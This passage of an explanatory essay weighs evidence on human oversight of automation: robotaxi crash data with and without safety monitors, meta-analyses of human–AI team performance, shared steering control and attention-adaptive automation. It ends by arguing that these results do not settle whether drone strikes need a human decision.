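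This evidence doesn't show whether an attentive supervisor would make a Waymo even safer. Of Waymo's 89 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 25 happened outside driverless operation. Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for those 25.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis offer little basis for comparing cars with and without a safety monitor, because nearly all the miles in the available crash data were driven with one on board. The company started with monitors and later removed many of them. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period after the service opened in Austin in June 2025. The news site Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles over roughly 800,000 miles. Fortune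 (2026) reports Electrek's conclusion that this was nearly four times as often as Tesla's own figure for human drivers.

Some of those crashes were very minor. In one, the car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which many people would never report. Teoh and colleagues discarded more than three-quarters of the crashes in their sample for similar reasons, so Electrek's ratio may be much too high.

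Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* gives Tesla's own count for the cars with no employee on board. From 22 January to 18 October 2026, Tesla recorded no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

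Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments over the same 3.1 million miles. If that is right, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 60 chance of having none. Tesla also estimates that human drivers would have had 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and an equally safe fleet would have about a 60 percent chance of having none. The airbag figure is therefore encouraging, if the human estimate suits the slow streets where the robotaxis mostly drive, but the distance is too short to learn much about pedestrians.

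Humans kept some control after the monitor was removed. Tesla's remote operators can drive the car, whereas Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* reports Electrek's finding that five crashes followed a remote takeover, at speeds from 0.4 to 9 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders can't tell whether five crashes is a lot for the number of takeovers.

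The public figures can't show whether the monitors made the cars safer, because Electrek's rate for the monitored cars counts every reported crash, while Tesla's figures for the unmonitored cars count injuries and other serious outcomes. The software and the routes have also changed. Tesla leaves its San Francisco Bay Area service out of the driverless figures because the law there requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving.

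### People and AI in experiments

Laboratory experiments, unlike the crash records, can compare how people alone, an AI alone and both together perform the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

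On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across three tasks, two of which show this contrast clearly.

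| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are nearly guessing, as they were with the hotel reviews, can't tell, so they overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

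The type of task also mattered. Pairs performed worse on tasks with a fixed set of answers and better on tasks such as writing or making images, although the gain was small enough to be chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference.

Later work qualifies this finding but does not overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that some of the loss comes from how researchers run the experiments, since people need feedback to learn when an adviser is wrong. It also notes that combining separate human and AI judgements with a statistical rule often beats either alone. This fits the West Point result, where cadets who answered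 before seeing the AI's advice seldom switched to a wrong answer.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven medical studies and found that in three, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI did better than the unaided person, and people did not correct enough of its mistakes.

The largest update covers generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as in the pain pump, though this is a correlation. The exact numbers may change because AI agents searched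 for the papers and extracted the data with only small human checks.

The task in these experiments is closer to using a screen that recommends a target than to using a car. The experiments also measure performance on a set task, where nothing unforeseen is likely to happen. A person who slightly lowers the average score might still be worth keeping in the loop for rare emergencies that the experiments don't include.

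### Both hands on the wheel

Emergency braking and Level 3 driving pass control back and forth. In shared control, the driver keeps steering while a motor turns the wheel towards the path the car has calculated, with a force such as

torque = K × (wanted wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

up to a cap. Suppose K is 0.5 newton-metres per degree. If the car wants 4 degrees of steering and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver feels a push of 2 newton-metres, and can give way or resist. A driver who has seen a pothole resists, and one who hadn't noticed the bend gives way.

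When the driver and the motor steer together, there is no handover. The driver's hands are already on the wheel and can feel how the motor is steering, so some of the problems Bainbridge described with lost skill and awareness should be smaller. But the driver gains little, because they still have to steer. The driver and the motor may also push against each other over small differences, and a driver who comes to rely on the motor may steer badly when it stops helping.

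De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink wrote a debate in which one of them argued for shared control and another for traded control. They eventually agreed that the better choice depends on the surroundings. Traded control works better where driving is simple, because the machine can do the whole job. Shared control works better where driving is moderately complex, because the machine is useful but will sometimes be wrong.

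Cooperative steering brings a mild form of this to ordinary cars. The IIHS study of it is encouraging, but it recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they crashed less. Buyers of different makes of car may also differ in how cautious they are.

Another approach changes the amount of automation according to how alert the operator is. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center described a system for people doing flight-like tasks on a computer. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain waves, and the computer calculated an index of engagement:

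engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves tend to be stronger when a person is alert, and the slower alpha and theta waves when a person is relaxed or drowsy. The computer gave a tracking task back to the person when the index fell and took it over again when the index rose, regulating attention much as a thermostat regulates temperature. In a later experiment by Frederick Freeman and colleagues, people tracked the target better under this rule than when it was reversed.

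Handing a task back to a person only when their brain waves suggest they are drifting off may give up less automation than making them do the task all the time. This would be hard to do in a real cockpit or car, because brain waves are a noisy measure of attention and handing the wheel to someone who is falling asleep could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A machine that keeps changing how much it does also makes mode confusion more likely, in which the person loses track of what the machine is doing.

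### Why these results don't carry over to strikes

Crash studies and laboratory experiments can't settle whether a drone strike needs a human decision, because they depend on researchers being able to tell a good result from a bad one. Researchers can establish whether a car hit something or a hotel review is fake. After a strike, people may dispute for years whether the target was lawful, or never find out. The Pentagon first counted the Kabul strike as a success, and reversed that assessment after journalists had reconstructed the driver's day. A record of strikes in places that no journalist reaches would probably include similar mistakes counted as successes. Even with every fact known, two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the harm to civilians was excessive.

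Past accuracy is also weaker evidence of future performance in war than on the road, because enemies adapt. Waymo's record over 50 million miles is a reasonable guide to its next million on similar roads, since cyclists don't try to fool its cars. An army that learns how a targeting system recognises a tank will build decoys or hide its tanks among things the system ignores, so good results one month may lead to bad ones the next. People can be fooled too, so this doesn't favour either human control or autonomy.

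Finally, some reasons for keeping a person in the loop have nothing to do with accuracy. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object to a machine deciding to kill someone even if it made fewer mistakes, because they think a person should make that decision and answer for it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In such cases it is useful to ask whether the AI helps the person do better than they would alone, and in their experiments it usually did. But someone who accepts the moral argument can't assume that the person will catch the machine's mistakes, because in the experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person often made the result worse.
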